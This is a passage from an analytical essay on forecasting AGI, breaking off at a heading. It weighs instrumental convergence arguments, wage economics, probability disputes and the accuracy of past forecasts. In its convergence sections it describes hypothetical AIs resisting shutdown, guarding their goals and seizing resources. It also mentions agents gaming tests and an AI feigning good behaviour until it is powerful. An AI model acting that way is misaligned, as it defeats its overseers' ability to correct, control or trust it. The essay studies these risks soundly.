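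A spectator's confidence that Deep Blue will win does not come from guesses about its moves. Suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the spectator would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move of either program, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably has a strength the spectator missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

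To predict Deep Blue's success, a forecaster needs to know its goal and its past results against comparable opponents. Neither is available for full AGI. By definition, full AGI would at least match people at intellectual work, and tests of earlier systems could show where it is likely to do better. However, a single rating is a simplification even in chess. A story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) describes a rating gap as many small differences in skill that mostly favor the same player. An AI's advantages over people may be less consistent, because AI systems improve unevenly. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas in a conflict with an AI, a government would start with control of the army and the power stations.

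The goal is harder to establish. A forecaster could infer an AI's goal from what it has brought about in the past, but that record may fit several goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that developers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its behaviour in training had fitted both the goal of opening chests and the goal of collecting keys. Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as AI systems learn from a wider range of situations. But an AGI with far more power than any earlier system would be in a situation its training might not have covered.

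Superior skill therefore supports only a conditional forecast. If an AGI is much more capable than everyone who opposes it, and starts from a reasonable position, it will probably achieve its goals. Using this to predict what will happen requires some idea of what those goals are.

### Goals that help with most other goals

Some features of a plan may be predictable even when its purpose is unknown. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

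The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture about that paper, he applied it to a chess-playing robot:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, such as winning chess games.
2. It cannot win any more games after someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that.
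3. If someone changes its goal, its later actions will no longer serve the present one, so it will protect its goal.
4. Better algorithms would improve everything it does afterwards, so it will try to improve itself.
5. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it will try to acquire more of them, even if this harms others.

Omohundro supports the first step by arguing that irrational agents waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up anywhere it likes better than where it started. An AI able to redesign itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. He also allows exceptions to the third step. For instance, an AI might adopt a desire for revenge and tell its rivals about it to deter them from attacking.

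*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) combines instrumental convergence with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, people cannot infer a superintelligence's final goal from its intelligence, but they can still use instrumental convergence to predict some of its behaviour. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge, whereas an action can be useful for many different goals without anyone having an urge to do it, as with filing a tax return to stay out of trouble.

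Even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek unlimited resources. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck its count. If the chance of an undetected mistake began at 1 per cent and halved with each check, ten checks would reduce it to about 0.001 per cent, and an eleventh would still help slightly. The AI would continue only if it had nothing better to do and the extra checks had no drawbacks that mattered to it.

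### Whether most goals favour power

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible would delay the delivery if it gathered resources first.

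Gallow tests the argument with a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Before learning anything about those desires, we have no reason to expect one outcome to satisfy the agent more than another. So in a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would gain it resources.

He does find three weaker tendencies. One is that an agent with at least three options is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one of his examples, the probabilities of choosing the three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent instead of a third each.

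The agent also tends to choose actions that leave it more options later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and taking a prize ends the game. It has a one in ten chance of liking today's prize best, so it waits nine times in ten.

The agent's remaining tendency is to preserve its desires, for a similar reason. Keeping them lets it choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to a third. When each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

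None of these tendencies is a general preference for survival. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because more of the possible plans begin with roulette, an agent that can commit to a plan is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

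Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. He defines power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less probable. Suppose one option lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another lets it choose among A, B and C. An agent with random goals has a one in three chance of liking C best. Otherwise, the options are equally good and it picks one at random, so it takes the option that gives it more power two-thirds of the time. An agent would almost certainly take an option that improved its prospects whatever it wanted, as extra money or computing power might, and would even accept some risk to get it.

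Tarsney applies this reasoning to survival. A surviving agent can usually do nothing, which affects the world in roughly the same way as its destruction, but it also has other options. Gallow's results partly support this, since a working AI usually has more choices ahead of it than a destroyed one. But Tarsney assumes that an AI that refuses to shut down and then does nothing brings about the same outcome as one that obeys. Gallow allows the AI to care about the difference, as it would if developers had successfully trained it to obey, though not if it cared only about the number of paperclips.

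Tarsney also accepts that his result may have limited use for prediction, because real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. If one option offers A or B and another offers B or C, neither gives the agent more power in Tarsney's basic sense, and an agent with random goals is equally likely to choose either. He thinks convergence is more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. If one option allowed any of 1,000 outcomes and another allowed only ten of them, an agent with random goals would choose the first 99.5 per cent of the time.

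Figures like these depend on how a forecaster divides the future into outcomes, just as historical forecasts depend on the choice of reference class. Thorstad makes this objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose an AI can shut down or move into any of nine other states. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the AI will choose to shut down only 10 per cent of the time. Now suppose that "Dreamland", a set of 91 harmless states that the AI can never leave, such as counting sheep in different ways, replaces shutdown. The AI will choose to enter Dreamland 91 per cent of the time. A sensible AI would probably treat being shut down and counting sheep for ever almost alike, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

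Thorstad's broader objection is that to predict a catastrophe, a forecaster has to show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that they would want it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that systems trained on human writing understand our values too well to pursue one goal so blindly. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

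This is better evidence about what the model knew than about how it would act. The research agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment probably also knew that people did not want them to game the tests, and some did it anyway. However, gaming a test is very different from seizing power.

Other critics question the ideas behind the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing accounts supports the dangerous forms of convergence. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue something it wants. That may be right, but an AI could still protect its goals because it cares now about what happens later.

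Competition would also favour AI systems that seek resources, as Hutter expected, however rational they are. If 1 per cent of AI systems doubled in number every year while the others stayed constant, they would make up 91 per cent of the total after ten years. So even if most AI systems began with no interest in expanding, those that did expand would become the majority unless people or other AI systems stopped them.

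### Wages and work after AGI

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is far more detailed than these arguments. It describes a world built on brain emulation. The emulated people, or "ems", think much as the originals did, but companies can copy them. Hanson uses standard economics to work out how they would live:

1. Companies make more copies of an em as long as its work is worth more than it costs to run.
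2. The copies increase the supply of labour, which lowers wages.
3. Copying stops being profitable when wages have fallen to the cost of running an em, so most ems earn barely enough to exist.
4. Employers prefer the most productive minds, so most ems are copies of a few hundred people and work for most of their waking hours.

Cheap computing would also allow a very large population. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a person, and the world economy to double every few weeks. He suggests this era might last only a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to a typical em.

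These results hold only if brain emulation arrives before other kinds of AGI and ems remain much like people. Companies must also compete freely, with no government or dominant company restricting the number of copies, and property and contracts must remain in force.

Critics can reject any of these. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, not brain scans, which weakens the forecasts Hanson bases on human psychology. Companies might also modify ems until research on human behaviour no longer applied to them. A government could ban unlimited copying or give ems legal rights, and either would change the supply of labour.

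However, the argument about wages does not depend on brain emulation. If full AGI could do any intellectual job for about $4 an hour, roughly what Chen and colleagues' agents cost, and companies could run as many copies as they liked, few employers would pay a person much more for the same work. If the cost then halved every year, the wage would fall to 25 cents an hour after four years. People might still earn more where customers preferred a human or the law required one.

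Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. Hanson expects people who own land or shares in companies to become much richer as the economy grows. But their wealth would be secure only if governments, companies and AI systems continued to respect the property of people who no longer contributed much work. Economists can use supply and demand to predict wages under a given set of rules, but not to predict who will make those rules.

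### Limits on any agent

Some forecasts require no knowledge of an AGI's goals or of the society around it. If nothing can travel faster than light, the volume of space that an AI spreading from Earth can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and the two-hundredth year, that volume would become eight times as large, while resources that doubled every year would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30. Exponential growth in matter and energy must therefore end. Bostrom adds that the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually make further colonization impossible.

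These limits are a poor guide to the first years after AGI. Ord notes that in his growth models, a ceiling may lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point. An AI could take over every power station on Earth without coming close to the limits on interstellar expansion.

Chaos limits how well any agent can predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, so nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would add only about four bounces. A superintelligence would face the same problem. But chaos limits control only when an agent cannot keep correcting what happens, and a superintelligence that could rebuild the machine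 might not need to predict the ball.

Mathematics also limits what an AGI could compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have also proved that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. But an AGI would not need perfect solutions to transform the world, just as Deep Blue did not need to play perfectly to beat the world chess champion.

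A forecast based on these limits is safe only if it claims no more than they imply. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. Even at 10^30 guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10^39 years, so it is safe to predict that no AI will find such a key by trying every value. A forecast that the encrypted message will stay secret is less safe, because an AI might discover a flaw in the encryption method or persuade someone to hand over the key.

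### Safe forecasts and informative ones

The table below ranks the four kinds of forecast, starting with the one that assumes least.

| Basis | What it assumes | Example of a forecast | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical limits | Established physics and mathematics | No AI will send a message faster than light | Present theories are wrong where nobody has tested them |
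| Instrumental convergence | AI systems pursue goals fairly rationally | An AI with long-term goals will tend to resist shutdown | Its goals include obedience or restraint |
| Superior skill | A known goal and a large advantage over opponents | The AI will achieve its goal | Forecasters have misjudged its goal or its advantage |
| Economics of copied labour | Cheap copies, free competition and stable laws | Wages for intellectual work will fall to the cost of running an AI | Governments or dominant companies restrict copying |

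Forecasts lower in the table are generally more informative about how people would live, but they can go wrong in more ways. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. "Wages will fall" is at least as likely as "wages will fall to 25 cents an hour", since the second forecast cannot come true without the first.

Forecasts that make more assumptions are not always more useful. Hanson forecasts wages and working hours in detail but assumes that property rights will survive. The instrumental convergence argument needs far fewer assumptions and bears more directly on whether people will stay in control, but it supports only a tendency of uncertain strength. Whether that tendency would matter depends on what AI systems want. Gallow concludes that researchers need to study which desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.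 Evidence from such research could make forecasts more reliable and more informative, because forecasters would no longer have to treat an AI's goals as random.

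## Whether an unprecedented event can be given a probability

Research into AI systems' goals might improve some forecasts, but governments may have to act before it finishes. Until then, they need some idea of how likely each outcome is, and writers disagree about whether anyone can justify such an estimate for an unprecedented event. In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, both popular bloggers, argued about this in the case of existential risk from AI, the danger that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

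### Cowen and Alexander

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen says he thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes that would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is only one distant possibility among many. He also distrusts long arguments about the danger. Destruction is easier to describe than a working future society, so he thinks people who keep arguing talk themselves into pessimism.

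Cowen's case for going ahead with AI also depends on his expectation that radical technological change will come soon, whatever anyone decides about AI. Americans have lived most of their lives without such change and in physical safety, which he thinks may also end. He argues that the future without AI is therefore uncertain too, and might bring no benefits in return, while AI could bring immense ones, including help with other existential risks. He adds that waiting could let China take the lead, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

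Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not be a reason to assume it was safe.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected all three candidates. The first is based on the fact that no past invention killed everyone, but a critic could instead count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor. The second is that extinction has a 1 per cent chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. The third is that anything unproven has no chance of happening. As an example of the third, Alexander recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread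 between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right to criticise Cowen for putting extinction on a par with every other distant possibility. Many different scenarios could end in extinction. If a forecaster lists 100 equally likely scenarios and everyone dies in 30 of them, the chance of extinction is 30 per cent, however unlikely each scenario is. But much of Cowen's case depends on the claim that there is no safe status quo, which Alexander did not answer. That claim has a different weakness, because even if great changes are coming anyway, governments may be able to affect how fast AI develops, and a society that slows down can speed up again later. Cowen is also not entirely agnostic, since he expects the good effects to outweigh the bad considerably.

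A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* made a narrower objection. Engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-term effects of nuclear power. People may likewise be able to judge whether a particular AI system is dangerous without foreseeing what AI will do to civilization.

Cowen and Alexander exchanged further replies, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original post, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*. In April, Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution (2023) for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk was high. He thought that if the risk was 99 per cent, or even 30 per cent, someone should be able to model how the disaster would happen. He accepted that the lack of such a paper did not make the claims wrong.

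Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would help much. He aimed to show that AI might plausibly seek power against its developers' intentions. He thought most people who found this credible would want researchers to investigate it, whether they put the chance at 10 or 90 per cent.

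### Why ignorance fixes no number

Alexander also claimed that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. This follows from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

If each possible outcome of AGI is given equal probability, the probability of a bad outcome depends on how the outcomes are listed, even with no new information about AGI. If the list is "good" and "bad", it is one half. If the list is "good", "neutral" and "bad", it is one third. Splitting "bad" into "extinction" and "permanent dictatorship" then raises it back to one half.

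Dividing up time causes the same problem. Someone who knows nothing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the next hundred years would have to say 50 per cent. If they instead consider each decade separately, and give a catastrophe a 50 per cent chance in every decade that begins without one, the chance over the whole century is 99.9 per cent.

Alexander saw this difficulty in the starship case, where he objected that a list of scenarios may mix vague ones with very specific ones. His own estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction does not come from the rule either, since he says he has thought about the question a great deal. Such an estimate needs evidence or argument, because ignorance alone gives no more reason to choose 33 per cent than 3 per cent. Cowen's word "distant" needs the same support, because it is also a judgement of probability, though a vaguer one.

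### The case against using such probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has the evidence or theory that such numbers need. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic:

1. **Induction** uses the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases, which is an extreme form of the reference-class problem.
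2. **Deduction** uses a reliable model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. Physics then allows them to estimate the damage. No one has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
3. **Subjective judgement** relies on the forecaster's record instead of an explanation. But someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction, and informed people's estimates of the AI risk differ enormously.

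Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on forecasts of unique events. In their view, a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and they do not think an unexplained number provides one. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

They also argue that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that the second says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better under one common scoring rule.

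An evaluator could test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks by looking only at the 1 per cent forecasts. If the forecaster gave 1 per cent to each of 1,000 independent events, about ten should happen. If those forecasts were right, the chance that none would happen is about 1 in 23,000, so that result would be strong evidence that they were too high. But this test needs many rare events of a similar kind. A good record on floods and bankruptcies would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by AI.

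Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that produce them. They say there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected there that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in their essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

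### Speculative risks and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, puts less weight on the size of a risk than on the kind of uncertainty it involves. It calls a risk speculative if further research might show that the risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that have not happened yet, so more observation would do little to resolve the uncertainty.

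They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users, the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They expect ordinary testing to catch many problems. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more important work. They regard an AI that deliberately behaves well until it has enough power as an engineering problem, and they think better AI could also help detect such behavior.

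A speculative risk can be large enough to matter. If there are nine chances in ten that the true risk is zero and one in ten that it is 30 per cent, the overall probability is 3 per cent. Ben Garfinkel observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to start at something like 10 per cent on first hearing of such a risk. If research could settle the question completely, an estimate of 10 per cent should fall to zero nine times out of ten, which is a good reason to do the research first if it can be finished before the danger arrives.

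Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks would help under almost any view of AI. The value of other measures depends on which view is right. Making powerful AI widely available would help people defend themselves if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That plan is reasonable if the warning signs come early enough, but adopting it means judging how likely that is.

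In May 2026 they again preferred resilience, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. One of their objections to extraordinary measures, as quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, is that these tend to "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". This objection is sensible for most technologies, because a government can learn from the first accidents. It is much weaker for extinction, and their 2024 essay acknowledged that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

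### Whether every decision implies a probability

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that nobody who has to make a decision can avoid probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost L. If p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, the expected saving is p × L, so the precaution pays if:

p > C / L

Spending $2 billion to prevent a loss of $100 billion is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2 per cent. A government that accepts these figures and still declines, purely to save money, is acting as if the probability were below 2 per cent, even if no one in it has named a number. Stating the number at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the 2024 essay written by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilistic forecasts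 let people keep track of who has been right about AI progress.

This reply is correct, but the decision shows only that the government treats the probability as below 2 per cent, which could mean 1 per cent or one in a million. The government may also have declined for another reason, such as doubting that the precaution would work or that it had the right to impose it.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that someone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if they had a definite probability for every event. But consistency does not make those probabilities accurate. Two people can both be consistent even if one acts as if the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent and the other as if it were 50 per cent. Officials therefore cannot avoid judging how likely events are, but they do not have to accept any particular forecaster's figure.

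### Alternatives to a single number

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published an example in which people treat the two differently. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely from that urn should think black is more likely.

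People who accept Knight's distinction need a way to choose without probabilities. One rule is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. This rule offers little help with AGI, because building it could lead to extinction, but so could not building it, for instance if AGI would have stopped a deadly pandemic. The rule ranks the two options equally even if one disaster is a thousand times more likely than the other. The distinction is also too sharp, since most real cases lie between known odds, as in roulette, and complete ignorance.

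**Imprecise probability** represents these degrees of ignorance with a range instead of a single number. Someone might hold that the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 60 per cent without favouring any figure within that range. If one option is better than another at every probability in the range, they should choose it. If it is better at some and worse at others, the most common rule permits either choice.

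The philosopher Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that such a person could reasonably turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose their range for an event is 5 to 60 per cent, and someone offers them two bets, one right after the other. The first wins $15 if the event does not happen and loses $12 if it does. The second wins $15 if it happens and loses $12 if it does not. Taking both earns $3 whatever happens. But the first bet is unfavourable if the probability is above about 56 per cent, and the second if it is below about 44 per cent, so the rule permits them to refuse both. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one. Defenders can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, although this adds a rule about planning to the one about ranges.

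The ends of the range also need a justification. Someone who cannot justify choosing 20 per cent over 25 will probably find it just as hard to justify a lower limit of 5 per cent over one of 3. This matters less than it would for a single number, because many decisions are the same with either lower limit.

**Unawareness** means being unable to list all the possible outcomes. Giving a range of probabilities does not solve this, because the range still has to be assigned to some outcome. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all, "something I have not thought of", but people tend to give it too little weight. When the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start, leaving out several important ones, the participants put far too little probability on "all other problems".

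A mechanic could correct this mistake by checking how many past breakdowns had causes missing from the list, but forecasters of AGI have no such record. Still, people are unaware of some possibilities in almost everything they do, and this does not usually prevent sensible choices. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry three times the expected load protects it against many surprises without having to identify them. Unawareness is therefore a good reason to leave a margin for error, but not to treat every option as equally promising.

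### Cluelessness

Even people who can estimate the immediate effects of a decision may have no idea of its effects over centuries. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), used this to object to judging actions by all their consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Small acts change who meets whom and which children are born, so the effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

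Hilary Greaves (2016) replied in *Cluelessness* that cases like the bandit's need not prevent a decision. The bandit has no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a distant disaster than that killing her will, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in the comparison and he can go by the effects he does foresee. This argument uses a limited form of the principle of indifference, which is more plausible here because each remote possibility on one side has an equally plausible counterpart on the other.

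She considers other cases harder. Saving children from malaria might make a country's population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and either result might be good or bad in the long run. There are reasons to expect each result, but no clear way to weigh them. A pause in AI development is similar. It might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might let less careful developers take the lead, as Cowen feared, and there is no reason to assume that these effects would cancel out.

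Someone who believes in single probabilities can answer that the feeling of cluelessness is just discomfort at making a difficult estimate. If so, the person should estimate each effect as well as possible and act on the net result. The cluelessness argument may also apply too widely. Nearly every important decision affects the distant future, so if the argument ruled out a judgement about pausing AI, it would also rule out most judgements about whether to fund hospitals or prevent wars.

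### Decisions that a wide range can settle

People can often decide whether to take a precaution without resolving these disputes. If someone puts the probability of an event between 5 and 60 per cent, a precaution that costs 2 per cent of the loss it would prevent is worth taking anywhere in that range. A precaution that costs 30 per cent of the loss is worth taking if the probability is 40 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent, so the range doesn't settle whether to take it.

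Few precautions are certain to work. If a precaution would prevent only a fifth of disasters, the probability of disaster has to be five times as high to justify taking it. The table shows how this changes the decision.

| Cost as a share of the loss | Precaution always works | Precaution works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Pays above 0.5%: take it | Pays above 2.5%: take it |
| 2% | Pays above 2%: take it | Pays above 10%: open |
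| 30% | Pays above 30%: open | Never pays: reject it |
| 70% | Pays above 70%: reject it | Never pays: reject it |

Ngo's remark about 10 and 90 per cent makes sense for the cheapest measures in this table. Research on whether AI systems seek power costs little compared with a catastrophe, so people with very different estimates can agree to fund it. They will find it harder to agree on a long halt to AI development, which would cost far more and might not work.

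In the open cases, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. A very cautious government might act on the top of the range, 60 per cent, and pay for the precaution that costs 30 per cent of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor want those who propose restrictions to justify them, which in practice means giving more weight to the bottom of the range. At 5 per cent, the same precaution is not worth its price. A better forecast might not settle this disagreement, because it is about how governments should use their power.

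The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. If this makes the loss 1,000 times as large, the threshold of 30 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent, which settles the open case. If the loss is infinite, any precaution with the slightest chance of helping seems worth any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness justifies believing in God.

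A larger possible loss does not help us decide whether to take a precaution that could cause the same disaster. Suppose that strict controls on AI would lower the risk of extinction from one cause by 3 percentage points but raise it from another by between 1 and 5 points. The net effect could be anything from a 2-point fall to a 2-point rise in the total risk, which is the kind of uncertainty that troubles Greaves.

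New evidence can settle some open cases without producing a precise probability. In the earlier example, the precaution always works and costs 30 per cent of the loss, and the probability of catastrophe is between 5 and 60 per cent. A test result would make the precaution worthwhile across that whole range if it were a little more than eight times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not. A result more than 3.5 times as likely when no catastrophe is coming would justify rejecting the precaution across the whole range.

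## The accuracy of long-range forecasts, and what experts now predict

The weight a forecast about AGI deserves depends partly on how accurate similar forecasts have been. Researchers have scored old predictions about technology, world politics and AI. Some forecasters did much better than guesswork, but the scores depend heavily on how researchers treat predictions too vague to check.

### Old predictions about technology

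In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that judges, in hindsight, considered about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. If "very likely" means a chance of 80 or 90 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were about right on computing and communications and badly overconfident elsewhere. The cost of computing fell steadily over the period, which probably made computing easier to forecast.

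Carie Mullins and three co-authors examined a large collection of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Many forecasts did not state anything measurable, so the team had to interpret them and rated how much interpretation each one needed. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

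Such studies rarely show how difficult the forecasts were. For example, someone who predicted in 1990 that computers would be faster by 2010 was right, but nearly everyone else expected the same. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises, because forecasters had seldom given probabilities and there was usually no simple forecast to compare theirs with, such as one that assumed current trends would continue.

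Two writers who studied well-known futurists reached opposite conclusions. For his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy hired the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Among the predictions that were clearly right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about a third of Heinlein's.

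The programmer Dan Luu was much less impressed in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He scored Kurzweil at 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent, and he found several others' predictions too vague to score. The economist Bryan Caplan, who bets money on precisely worded predictions, got 100 per cent. Luu thought that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth, and that the inaccurate ones tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to everything.

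Part of this disagreement is about who counts as a futurist, and part is about how to score vague predictions. Suppose that of a writer's 100 predictions, 20 come true, 30 fail and 50 are too vague to judge. The writer scores 40 per cent if the vague ones are left out, 20 per cent if they count as failures and 45 per cent if each earns half a point. Kurzweil graded 127 of his own 147 predictions for 2009, or 86 per cent, as entirely or essentially correct. Luu's 7 per cent covers a different set of predictions, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

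A score of a little under half is better than it sounds, because most specific predictions about the distant future would fail if people made them at random. Karnofsky's results are therefore some evidence that people can foresee a few features of the world several decades ahead. However, all these writers were predicting what people would invent and do.

### Probabilities over 25 years

Forecasts that state a probability for a precisely worded event avoid the problem of vagueness. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely certain slow-moving political changes were to happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or its borders shifting. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

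Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. Expertise can therefore remain useful over decades in some fields, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and an intelligence explosion would bring rapid change.

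They also checked how much the result depended on chance events. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022 increased the specialists' advantage, while assuming a nuclear war before 2022 eliminated it. One rare event can therefore decide who looks like the better forecaster, which makes it very hard to rank forecasters of catastrophe by their records.

### Predictions of when AI would match people

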